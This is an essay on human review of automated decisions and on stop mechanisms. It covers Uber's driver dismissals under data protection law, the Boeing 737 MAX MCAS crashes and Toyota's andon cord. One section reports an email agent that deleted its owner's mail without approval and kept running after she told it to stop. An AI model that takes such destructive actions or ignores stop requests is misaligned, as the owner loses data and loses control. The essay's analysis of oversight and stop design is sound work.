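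Two preprints from 2026, also cited by Ghanem, report repeating a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson with AI coding agents. Knight and Leveson had compared 27 programs that people wrote independently from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The AI agents' programs also had substantial failures in common. Since people make shared errors too, replacing the second model with a person who has the same training as the first reviewer may not remove them.

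An organisation cannot take the correlation for its own pair of systems from any of these results. Ghanem proposes measuring it with known errors. The organisation divides the share of the first system's errors that the second system misses by the share it misses of errors from elsewhere. A result of 1 suggests independence. If the second system misses 30% of the first system's errors but 10% of errors that staff planted, the result is 3, and errors will get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two systems missed errors independently.

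The benefits office could run this test by adding real mistakes that its first system made last year to its seeded files. These mistakes might be subtler than the planted ones, which would raise the ratio even if the two systems had nothing in common. The office would still learn that its second system is poor at catching the errors it needs to catch.

Ghanem points out that an ordinary program can serve as a check, as a person or language model can. A program that looks for two identical wage entries from the same employer will find every such pair, however plausible the file looks to a language model. It can't determine whether the claimant really has two jobs, and it will miss any error it wasn't programmed to find. But for the errors it covers, it is probably a better second reviewer than another chatbot.

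### Making the second review different

A different reviewer can be worth having even if she is less accurate. If two reviewers miss errors with probabilities e₁ and e₂, the chance that both miss one is

e₁e₂ + r·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of errors. If a similar colleague also misses 10%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of errors get past both. If an outsider misses 20%, but the correlation with the first reviewer's misses is 0.1, then 3.2% get past both. The organisation should also count how often the outsider objects to sound recommendations, because a less accurate reviewer may do so more often.

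A second reviewer usually adds the most by using other evidence, because it can help even when the original evidence would mislead any competent reviewer. In the benefits office, telephoning the employer is a better check than asking another caseworker to read the same tax record, though it takes staff time and sometimes there is nobody to call. The organisation also has to decide in advance what finding would count against the recommendation. The FBI spent weeks collecting evidence about Mayfield without deciding what would make it doubt the fingerprint match.

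Hiding the first verdict takes less effort but removes only one source of shared error. The reviewer still has to repeat work that she could otherwise check quickly, which is why the FBI limits blind verification to certain cases. The suspect's background is often worth hiding too. One FBI examiner admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered its conclusion more sceptically if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. Once the reviewer has recorded her own answer, she can read the first reviewer's notes and look for anything she missed.

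A reviewer with another employer has less reason to protect a colleague's reputation. But outside review takes longer and lets more people know about a confidential case, a risk that worried the FBI throughout the Mayfield investigation. Different organisations also use words differently. The FBI distinguished between ruling Mayfield out and failing to identify him, but the Spanish police used "negativo" for both. An outsider also needs the power to change the result. Medicare's independent reviewer can reverse an insurer's denial, whereas the Spanish police could only tell the FBI that they disagreed.

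Changing the incentives can make reviewers look harder, but it doesn't improve their ability to spot errors, as the court's expert demonstrated. Paying a bonus for each error found would also encourage objections to sound matches, and in a criminal case a wrong objection can free the person who left the print. Paying reviewers the same whatever they conclude is safer, with seeded cases used to check that they refuse false matches much more often than true ones.

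## Dismissed drivers: what law requires of a human review

Uber also required two employees to agree before it closed the account of a driver its software suspected of fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq, and rejected the drivers' claim that software had dismissed them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same procedure and ruled for three of the four drivers.

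### What the two employees added

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes how Uber dismissed four drivers. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to spot suspicious behaviour. One driver, for example, had collected cancellation fees on a disproportionate number of rides in a short period, which the software treated as a sign of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's information. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final, but told only one what he or she had supposedly done.

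The appeal court did not think Uber had shown that its staff's part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is from *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the case. Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the decisions or what qualifications they had. The team worked in Kraków, and there was no sign that it had contacted three of the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

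The remaining driver lost because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Neither side disputed this, and the court considered it enough to make real human involvement plausible. That is a fairly low standard, because an interviewer can listen to a driver and still follow the software.

The two courts reached opposite results partly because the drivers, who had not disputed Uber's account of its procedure in the lower court (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), disputed it on appeal. Uber could then describe its protocols but not prove that anyone had followed them. The appeal judgment therefore doesn't establish that the Kraków staff never investigated anything. A company with the same procedure and good records of what its staff opened, asked and rejected might have won.

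Uber also refused to explain the decisions to the drivers, arguing that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court found a complete refusal disproportionate. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, explains that a company must disclose the factors it considered and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. A driver can't contest an accusation of fraud without knowing which rides it is about.

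The court decided a case against Ola Cabs, a rival company, on the same day. The case concerned three drivers' access to their data, including the "fraud probability scores" Ola calculated for them, although it is often mentioned together with the dismissals. Ola argued that the drivers were abusing their data rights because a union and Worker Info Exchange had helped with the requests. The court rejected this argument and ordered Ola to explain how it used the scores.

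### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

These cases depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

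A decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely confirms the automated result. Metikoš cites European guidance that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But real human involvement in the first decision removes all of Article 22's protections, including the right to contest the decision. The driver whom Uber interviewed therefore had no right under Article 22 to a second review, however badly the interview went.

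The Amsterdam court made this consequence harsher by limiting the GDPR's right to an explanation to automated decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was only partly automated. Under the Dutch reading, a platform that adds a conscientious human reviewer might owe the driver less explanation than one that adds nobody, even though the driver needs to know the accusation in either case.

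The EU Court of Justice closed a different gap in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how someone with a negative score asked SCHUFA to explain it and got only a basic description, because SCHUFA considered the details a commercial secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend, but the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

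The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A separate firm that sold fraud scores to a ride-hailing platform could therefore be responsible under Article 22 even if the platform's staff closed the accounts.

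How often staff agree with a score doesn't show how strongly they draw on it. Matched pairs of files, like those suggested for the benefits office, could show this if the files in each pair differed only in their score. Suppose staff dismiss the driver in 90% of the high-score files and 15% of the low-score files. The score then changes the result in at least 75% of the pairs, which should count as drawing strongly on it. If the figures were 55% and 50%, staff would mostly be deciding on the facts.

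#### The 2026 fine for temporary blocks

Article 22 also applies to decisions short of permanent dismissal. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mostly over an issue the appeal court had not had to decide. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that assisted with the case, reports that the authority treated temporary blocks for suspected fraud as automated decisions because no human took part in them. It reached the same conclusion about temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

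Uber says it will appeal. It told Reuters that the fraud blocks were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes the drivers Uber blocked for suspected fraud, so it isn't the total number of people the fine concerns. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, reports that the appeals could take several years.

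If the decision stands, a platform will not be able to postpone human review by calling a block provisional. This seems right, since a blocked driver immediately stops earning from the app. A platform might still justify an instant automatic block under one of the exceptions, for example after a credible report of an assault, but it would have to give the driver a quick way to contest the block.

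Reviewing individual objections is a less suitable remedy for automated pay. The Amsterdam court held in 2023 that Uber's dynamic pricing also affects drivers considerably, because its small effects add up over successive rides. Uber now faces a class action over pay and the allocation of rides. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* dates the case to 2 September 2026. In its summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation bringing the case cites a preliminary estimate it commissioned, in which 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before. A driver with 100 rides a week needs somebody to examine the pricing system, because she can't sensibly ask a human to review 100 fares.

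### The same driver under four rules

In an invented example, a driver often waits at a hospital where the app's map puts the pickup point on the wrong side of the building. Passengers fail to find her, the rides are cancelled, and she receives the cancellation fees. The software gives her a fraud score of 87 out of 100. The reviewer sees the score but not the map, her messages with the passengers, or any explanation from her. He clicks "confirm", and the platform closes her account. She objects the same day.

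| Rule | What the platform must do before dismissing her | What must follow her objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involve a human meaningfully, or rely on an exception | Under the contract or consent exception, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Platform Work Directive | Have a human take the decision, and give written reasons by the day it takes effect | A substantiated written reply within two weeks, and correction or compensation if the decision infringed her rights |
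| California's SB 947 | Have a human corroborate the software's output with other evidence | The corroboration rule applies whether or not she objects |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Provide safeguards if no human is meaningfully involved | Human intervention and a chance to make representations and contest |

Under Article 22, she has a strong case that the decision was solely automated. Her reviewer did even less than Uber said its staff did. The platform might argue that automated fraud checks are necessary for its contract with her, but it would then have to give her a human reviewer who can change the result and who considers her explanation about the hospital. Under the GDPR, the company has a month to report what it has done about such a request and can extend this to three months in complex cases. Article 22 doesn't specify what the human must look at or whether the same reviewer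 can handle the case again.

#### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more specific. It requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This could be read as allowing someone simply to click to approve an automated recommendation, and national laws will need to rule out that reading if the rule is to do more than put a person's name on the decision. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms cover self-employed drivers as well as employees.

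The driver would get written reasons and a contact person to discuss the facts with. If she asked for a review, the platform would have to send a precise and adequately substantiated reply within two weeks. "We reviewed your score and confirm our decision" should fail that standard because it doesn't address the map error she raised. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate her. It would also have to take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing the software if necessary. Fixing the hospital pickup point would protect other drivers from the same error.

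The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the authority to override decisions, and protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This goes beyond the oversight duties in Article 14(4) of the AI Act. The protection covers staff assigned to oversee and evaluate the system, but a platform might claim that an employee who answers individual objections has a different role, so national laws should name that employee explicitly.

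Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a state has implemented it, so the deadline alone doesn't give the driver a claim against the platform. If her country is late, she will have to rely on the GDPR and whatever employment law already protects her.

#### California's SB 947

SB 947 will apply from 1 July 2027. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes a ban on "relying on AI to decide to fire someone", apparently referring to this law. Employers will still be able to use a score, but Holland & Knight explain that a human must corroborate it with other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisor reviews or work product.

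This gives the driver the simplest argument of the four. Her reviewer had only the score, so the dismissal would be unlawful even if he had full authority and sincerely believed she was guilty. She would not need to prove the score was wrong. But she might first have to show that the law covers her, because Holland & Knight describe it as governing decisions about employees, and many app drivers in California work as independent contractors.

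The platform could also corroborate the score with evidence that adds very little. Suppose her file contains three automatic warnings, each triggered by cancellations at the same hospital. The map error that produced her score also produced these warnings, though together they look like a pattern of misconduct. A supervisor's report consisting only of "high fraud score, several warnings" adds little too, because it repeats what is already in the file. If courts accept such material as other evidence, employers can easily meet the rule.

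#### The UK's new test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The driver's reviewer would very probably fail this test, because his click closely resembles the hiring manager's in the recruitment example from the Information Commissioner's Office.

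Failing the test has milder consequences under the Act than under the EU rule. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. A platform that fails the test must tell the driver about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If it does, its use of software alone to dismiss her may be lawful. In the EU, the same dismissal would infringe Article 22 unless an exception applied.

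Worker Info Exchange warned in 2023 that an earlier British bill would strip workers of the protection that the Amsterdam drivers had relied on. The 2025 Act kept the right to object, but most of the protection now applies after the decision has been made. This makes the quality of the later review more important, but the Act doesn't expressly require a new reviewer or new evidence.

### A new reviewer, new evidence or more authority

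All these rules would be better than a review in which someone only clicks a button, but they reflect different ideas about why the first review failed. Some lawmakers have focused on the reviewer's authority, which is easy to grant and can apply to every kind of decision. By contrast, a detailed list of evidence that suits fare disputes may not suit complaints about dangerous driving. Protecting reviewers, as the directive does, also makes it easier for them to use their authority.

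Authority to refuse would not have helped the driver at the hospital, though, because a score of 87 gives her reviewer no reason to use it. The employees in Kraków apparently had considerable formal authority, since the unanimity rule let either of them save a driver's account by disagreeing, but Uber couldn't show that they had used it.

Requiring a different reviewer on appeal also addresses people's reluctance to admit their own mistakes. A manager who has accused a driver of fraud may read her explanation as an excuse. Using a new reviewer takes staff time, and a small platform may have nobody suitable and need to pay an outsider. The larger problem is that a second reviewer who sees the same score is likely to reach the same answer, as the second fingerprint examiner did with the same prints.

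New evidence can help even if the reviewer stays the same. Suppose 80% of drivers with scores like hers have committed fraud, so the odds of fraud are 4 to 1. Location data then show that she drove to the marked pickup point and waited there every time. If an honest driver is ten times as likely as a dishonest one to have such a record, the odds of fraud fall to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. The probability stays at 80% if a second person looks only at the score. The three automatic warnings don't change it either, if the 80% already accounts for her cancellations.

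Collecting evidence takes the most staff time of the three, but perhaps less than platforms fear. If a platform flags 10,000 drivers a year and spends half an hour interviewing each, it needs 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. Checking maps and messages would add time in disputed cases. Passengers may also not want a stranger to read their messages, and, as Uber argued, a detailed explanation could help real fraudsters adjust their behaviour. The platform can limit that risk by telling a driver which rides it suspects without publishing the exact number of cancellations that triggers a flag.

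Drivers who cheated will also have an explanation, and reviewers may be poor at judging who is lying. A rule that requires only a conversation could therefore add a reviewer's unreliable impression to an unreliable score. The conversation is most useful when the driver makes a claim the reviewer can check, such as a wrong pickup point that the reviewer can look up on a map.

BDK Advokati concludes from the Amsterdam judgment that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all relevant data, and that the person affected must have a real opportunity to express a view before the decision. Together, these three requirements set a better standard than any one of them alone. A law could also require a different reviewer for permanent dismissals, where errors are serious and there is time to find another reviewer. For a one-day block, it would probably be better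 to let the first available employee check the driver's explanation immediately.

### The account during the review

A dismissed driver can win in court and still be badly harmed by the wait. Uber had written to one of the Amsterdam drivers about the allegations by 4 August 2020, and the appeal court ruled 32 months later. A driver who had earned €600 a week after costs (an invented figure) and found no other work would have lost about €83,000 in that time. Worker Info Exchange quotes the court's concern that drivers could not recoup their investments and that an accusation of fraud might affect their taxi licences.

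The ruling did not end the dispute either. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Courts can act faster, as one did in a separate case that Uber had not defended. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week. That week ran from the judgment, however, so the deadline did little for any driver who had already been out of work for months.

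Under the GDPR, the directive and the UK Act, an objection does not automatically keep the driver's account open while the platform considers it. The driver therefore stays dismissed by default and bears the cost of a slow review. The platform can save money by delaying, because some drivers will find other work and drop their objections.

Whether the law should reverse this default depends on the allegation. Let q be the chance that the driver is innocent, W the income she would lose during the review, and F the losses that a guilty driver would cause in the same period. If the law gives both kinds of loss equal weight, the account should stay open when

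q × W > (1 − q) × F

or equivalently when q is greater than F/(F + W). Over two weeks the driver at the hospital would lose €1,200. If a dishonest driver would collect €200 in false fees, the account should stay open whenever the chance of innocence is above about 14%. She qualifies even before anyone checks the map, since one in five drivers with her score is innocent. The platform could also hold back any disputed fees until the review is over, which would reduce F to almost nothing.

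If a passenger reports an assault, however, F is so large that the platform should block the driver immediately, even if the report is probably mistaken. A faster review reduces the harm to an innocent driver whom the platform blocks, though it doesn't change the threshold, because W and F both grow with time. For these cases the law could require a review within a few days instead of the directive's two weeks.

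Keeping accounts open would encourage more guilty drivers to object, since each objection would give them another fortnight of work. A law could prevent this by pausing only the first dismissal for a given allegation and ending the pause when the platform has sent a reasoned reply. It could also require platforms to pay lost earnings to drivers they wrongly block, since reopening an account doesn't return two weeks' income. Having to pay for the delay would also give platforms a reason to check the map on the first day.

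## The Boeing 737 MAX and AI agents: when a stop does not end the action

A dismissed driver may wait weeks for a platform to answer an objection, but a pilot who objects to what an aircraft is doing may have only seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing all 346 people on board. Both crews used switches that interrupted the function.

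The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. But flight recorders logged what the software and the pilots did, so the accidents are an unusually precise record of what can happen after someone tries to stop a machine.

### Two ways to stop MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft was close to a stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added MCAS to correct the feel of the column. When a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.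 The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer with electric switches on the control wheel. Pressing a trim switch interrupted MCAS and could move the stabilizer back. But the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS could act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. Boeing designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would return the aircraft fully to neutral trim each time. If MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2 units and a pilot moved it back by only 1.5 each time, the aircraft would be 2.5 units out of trim after five rounds.

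The other way to stop MCAS was to use either of two cutout switches beside the thrust levers. Moving one to "cutout" removed power from the motor that moved the stabilizer, so MCAS could do nothing until somebody restored the power. But the pilots also lost their own electric trim and had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the motor from automatically pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column, probably the most natural response. The MAX disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to lower the nose even as a pilot pulled back.

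### Lion Air flight 610

Engineers in Denpasar, on Bali, installed a replacement sensor on 28 October 2018 that was wrong by 21 degrees, but the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain moved the switches to cutout, and the crew could then fly normally by trimming with the wheel. When he restored the power while working through a checklist, the nose dropped again, so he cut the power for the rest of the flight.

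He had found a stop that worked, but his written report, which listed three cockpit warnings, left out both the uncommanded stabilizer movements and the cutout. The switches were also back in their normal position after landing, so the engineers had one less clue.

Lion Air flight 610 took off in the same aircraft at about 6:20 the next morning, with 189 people on board. A stall warning began as the nose lifted and continued for most of the flight. When the crew first retracted the flaps, automatic trim lowered the nose for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS cannot work with the flaps extended, so the crew had disabled it for more than two minutes without knowing that it existed. The crew then retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS started at 6:25:27.

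At 6:26:00 MCAS moved the stabilizer for about seven seconds, until the captain pressed his trim switch. He held it for six seconds, releasing it at about 6:26:12, and MCAS started again at 6:26:17. KNKT's log lists 21 activations in just over five minutes, and the crew countered every one. By the benefits office's measures, the crew's record was perfect because every refusal changed what the aircraft did, but neither of the office's two rates would show that the changes lasted only a few seconds.

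Meanwhile, the first officer looked for a checklist on unreliable airspeed and then read it aloud. The choice was understandable because the cockpit displays showed an airspeed warning. But the crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer, the fault for which pilots use the cutout switches. Air traffic control also gave them eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem.

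At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention that he had been trimming constantly. MCAS activated five more times in the last minute. The first officer pulled the column with up to 103 pounds of force but pressed the trim switch only briefly. The trim reading fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where zero is fully nose-down. The recording ended at 6:31:54.

Cutting the power would have ended the cycle, as it had the evening before. The best time to do it was just after one of the captain's corrections, when the trim reading was usually above 5 units and the crew could still control their altitude. In the last half-minute, cutting the power would have left the stabilizer far out of position.

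Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew's manuals and training. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing had intended the alert for every 737 MAX, but the software activated it only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional gauge. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. KNKT also criticises the pilots' communication and notes the first officer's earlier difficulties in training. These problems probably made the outcome worse, but it is unreasonable to rely on pilots to choose the right stop for a function nobody has told them about.

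### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The next crew had more information. In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive with a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, says Boeing also sent information on MCAS to every 737 MAX operator four months before the second crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that regulators required airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

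Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and crashed after six minutes. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS, this time probably because a bird had broken off part of the sensor. According to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, the first officer recognised the problem and called for the cutout, and the pilots used the switches. That stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it, pushing the nose down. The crew now had only the hand wheel to move it back.

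The aircraft's speed made this harder. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, reports that the engines stayed at take-off thrust. Aerodynamic forces grow roughly with the square of speed, so flying 40% faster about doubles the load on the stabilizer. Luchtzak's *Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashes between Addis Ababa and Nairobi*, a forum discussion, quotes a Leeham News analysis which argues that even a slight trim error could make the wheel impossible to turn at that speed, and that the checklist gave no warning of this. This is an analyst's judgement rather than an investigator's finding, but it would explain why using the correct switches did not save the aircraft.

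The pilots seem to have restored the power, which would have brought back both their electric trim and MCAS. SKYbrary describes them as eventually unable to oppose MCAS even with their electric trim, and neither MCAS nor the electric trim could have moved the stabilizer with the power off.

Investigators disagreed about how much blame the crew deserved. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the event according to existing procedures. Both may be right. A crew that reduced thrust early and trimmed the aircraft before cutting power to the electric trim would have had a much better chance. But pilots had to take these steps in the right order, within a few minutes, amid several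 misleading warnings, and some crews will fail to do that.

### Limits on repeated activation

The FAA decided that safe flight must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable stabilizer failure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight control software that compares the two sensors and blocks MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The readings on the Lion Air flight differed by 21 degrees, so the software would have blocked every activation.

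The new software also limits MCAS to one activation each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets MCAS, which can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value. So if a sensor gets stuck at a high reading, MCAS can push the nose down at most once. Another limit keeps the stabilizer within the range that pilots can counter with the control column alone.

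This last limit is useful because both sensors could fail in the same way, much as two similar reviewers can make the same mistake. Comparing the sensors would then not reveal the failure, but the pilots could still hold the nose up. The FAA also had Boeing test the force needed to turn the hand wheel, and concluded that it meets the rules up to the maximum operating speed.

### Five requirements for a stop

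The accidents suggest that a stop must reach whatever carries out the action, last until a person lifts it, arrive in time, and leave a safe state. The operator must also know that it exists. Neither of the original stops on the 737 MAX met all five requirements:

| Requirement | Trim switches | Cutout switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches what carries out the action | Yes, they reversed the motor | Yes, they removed its power |
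| Lasts until a person lifts it | No, MCAS could return after five seconds | Yes |
| Arrives in time | Yes, but the pilot had to keep responding | Only while the crew could still turn the wheel |
| Leaves a safe state | Only if the pilot restored neutral trim | Only if the aircraft was already near neutral trim |
| The operator knows about it | Yes, but not that MCAS would return | Yes, but the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS called for it |

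Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but does not specify how long the halt must last. A designer who checked only that pressing the button stopped the movement would have approved the 737 MAX's trim switches.

### An email agent that ignored its owner's messages

Software agents can raise the same problems. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, for example by reading, sorting and deleting email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She instructed it to suggest what to archive or delete but take no action until she told it to (Willison, 2026).

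The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. It kept running commands, including one with a note to continue until everything old was gone. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the computer that hosted the agent. Ending the program there stopped the agent.

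The amount of damage is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. Both rely on Yue's account, which describes one person's experience with one program and can't show how often agents behave this way. But her screenshots are good evidence that her messages did not stop the work.

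Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can work with. Her original instruction got lost in the process. That explains why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since her stop messages were new. The program may not have passed them to the model until it finished a series of steps, or the model may have received them and carried on. The first fault would require a change in how the program handles messages. Delivering messages faster would not fix the second, which would be in the model's behaviour.

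### Messages to the model and control over its access

Yue's messages were requests to the model. A request works only if the program delivers it promptly, the model gives it priority over the task, and compaction doesn't later remove it. Ending the program requires none of this, because it stops the software that runs the model. Withdrawing the agent's access to the email account also works, and it stops any other copy of the agent that uses the same access.

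A chat window can mislead users, who will reasonably expect typing "stop" to halt the task. The developer could make this work by having ordinary code recognise the word and suspend the task before the model receives the message. A visible stop button on the phone would be clearer, since people also use "stop" in normal instructions.

A stop must also stay in effect after a restart. If the computer automatically reopens the program after a crash or update, the agent might resume the old task, as the benefits office's overnight job could. The stop should therefore be stored outside the conversation, as a setting that only the user can change.

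Even a good stop takes time to use. If an agent acts at a rate r, the number of actions before it halts is

r × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the control to work)

In a hypothetical example, an agent deletes two emails a second. Its owner needs 60 seconds to notice, 90 to reach the computer, and 10 to end the program, so she loses 320 emails. A stop button on her phone that cuts the 90 seconds to 10 would halve the loss to 160. If the email service instead limited the agent to one deletion every five seconds, she would lose only 32, even without the phone button. Like the limits on MCAS, a rate cap reduces the damage done before anyone notices a problem.

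Yue's emails would have been better protected if the agent could read them and list the ones to delete, while the email service blocked any deletion she had not approved. She would then have been a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and it would not have mattered that the agent lost her instruction. But people asked to approve thousands of deletions will soon click without reading. Grouping the emails by sender would help, as would moving them to a folder from which she could restore them for a month.

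Users should test the stop under realistic conditions. Yue's instruction had worked well on a practice inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. A company could run an agent on a full-sized copy of an inbox, stop it halfway, and count how many more emails it deletes. The company should then restart the computer and check again an hour later. Checking only the first few seconds would miss a fault like the one in MCAS.

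### When stopping midway is dangerous

An immediate halt is sometimes worse than continuing. During take-off, a crew can abandon the flight only while enough runway is left to brake. After a speed called V1, it is generally safer to take off even with a fault. On Lion Air flight 610, an automatic voice announced V1 at 6:20:32, and the stall warning began three seconds later. The recorder had already logged the disagreement between the sensors during the take-off run, but the cockpit displays did not show it, so the crew had no reason to stop until it was too late to do so safely.

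Software can also get stuck between two safe states. Suppose a job at the benefits office is paying 10,000 claimants, and an operator halts it after 6,000 payments. If the job records each payment immediately, the operator can later resume with the remaining 4,000. If it saves its records only at the end, restarting it would pay 6,000 people twice, and not restarting it would leave 4,000 unpaid.

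Programmers usually avoid this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A stop can then take effect when the current transaction ends, often within a fraction of a second. Some work has no such breaks. For example, an agent may be moving a company's records to a new system, and staff can't use either system until it finishes. Such an agent may need two controls, one that halts it at the next safe point and another that cuts its access immediately.

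The choice between them depends on what each further step does. Yue needed an immediate halt because it would save every email the agent had not yet deleted. For the payment job, it would be better to finish and record the current payment before stopping. An organisation should make these decisions before it starts the agent, and put the safe stopping points in ordinary code. If the model decides when it is safe to stop, the operator can again only request a stop.

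## Toyota and the US nuclear regulator: stopping work and hearing dissent

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call for help, and the line halts only if nobody solves the problem before the car reaches a fixed position where it is safe to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, hears its own staff's objections through a much slower procedure, with a written statement, a panel and an appeal. Both organizations decided in advance who must respond to a refusal and how quickly.

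### The andon cord

Toyota's signal system is called an andon. Suppose a worker can't get a door seal to sit properly and pulls the cord. According to Gemba Academy, a training company, this lights up her station's number on a board and plays a tune, so the team leader knows where to go. The line keeps moving while he walks over. If they fix the seal before the line reaches the fixed position, which marks the end of one complete job, he clears the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, it stops there.

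In a booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota gave two reasons for the delay between a worker pulling the cord and the line stopping. The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and it keeps the stations in step if the line does stop. Stopping the line immediately would interrupt other workers partway through tasks such as tightening a bolt.

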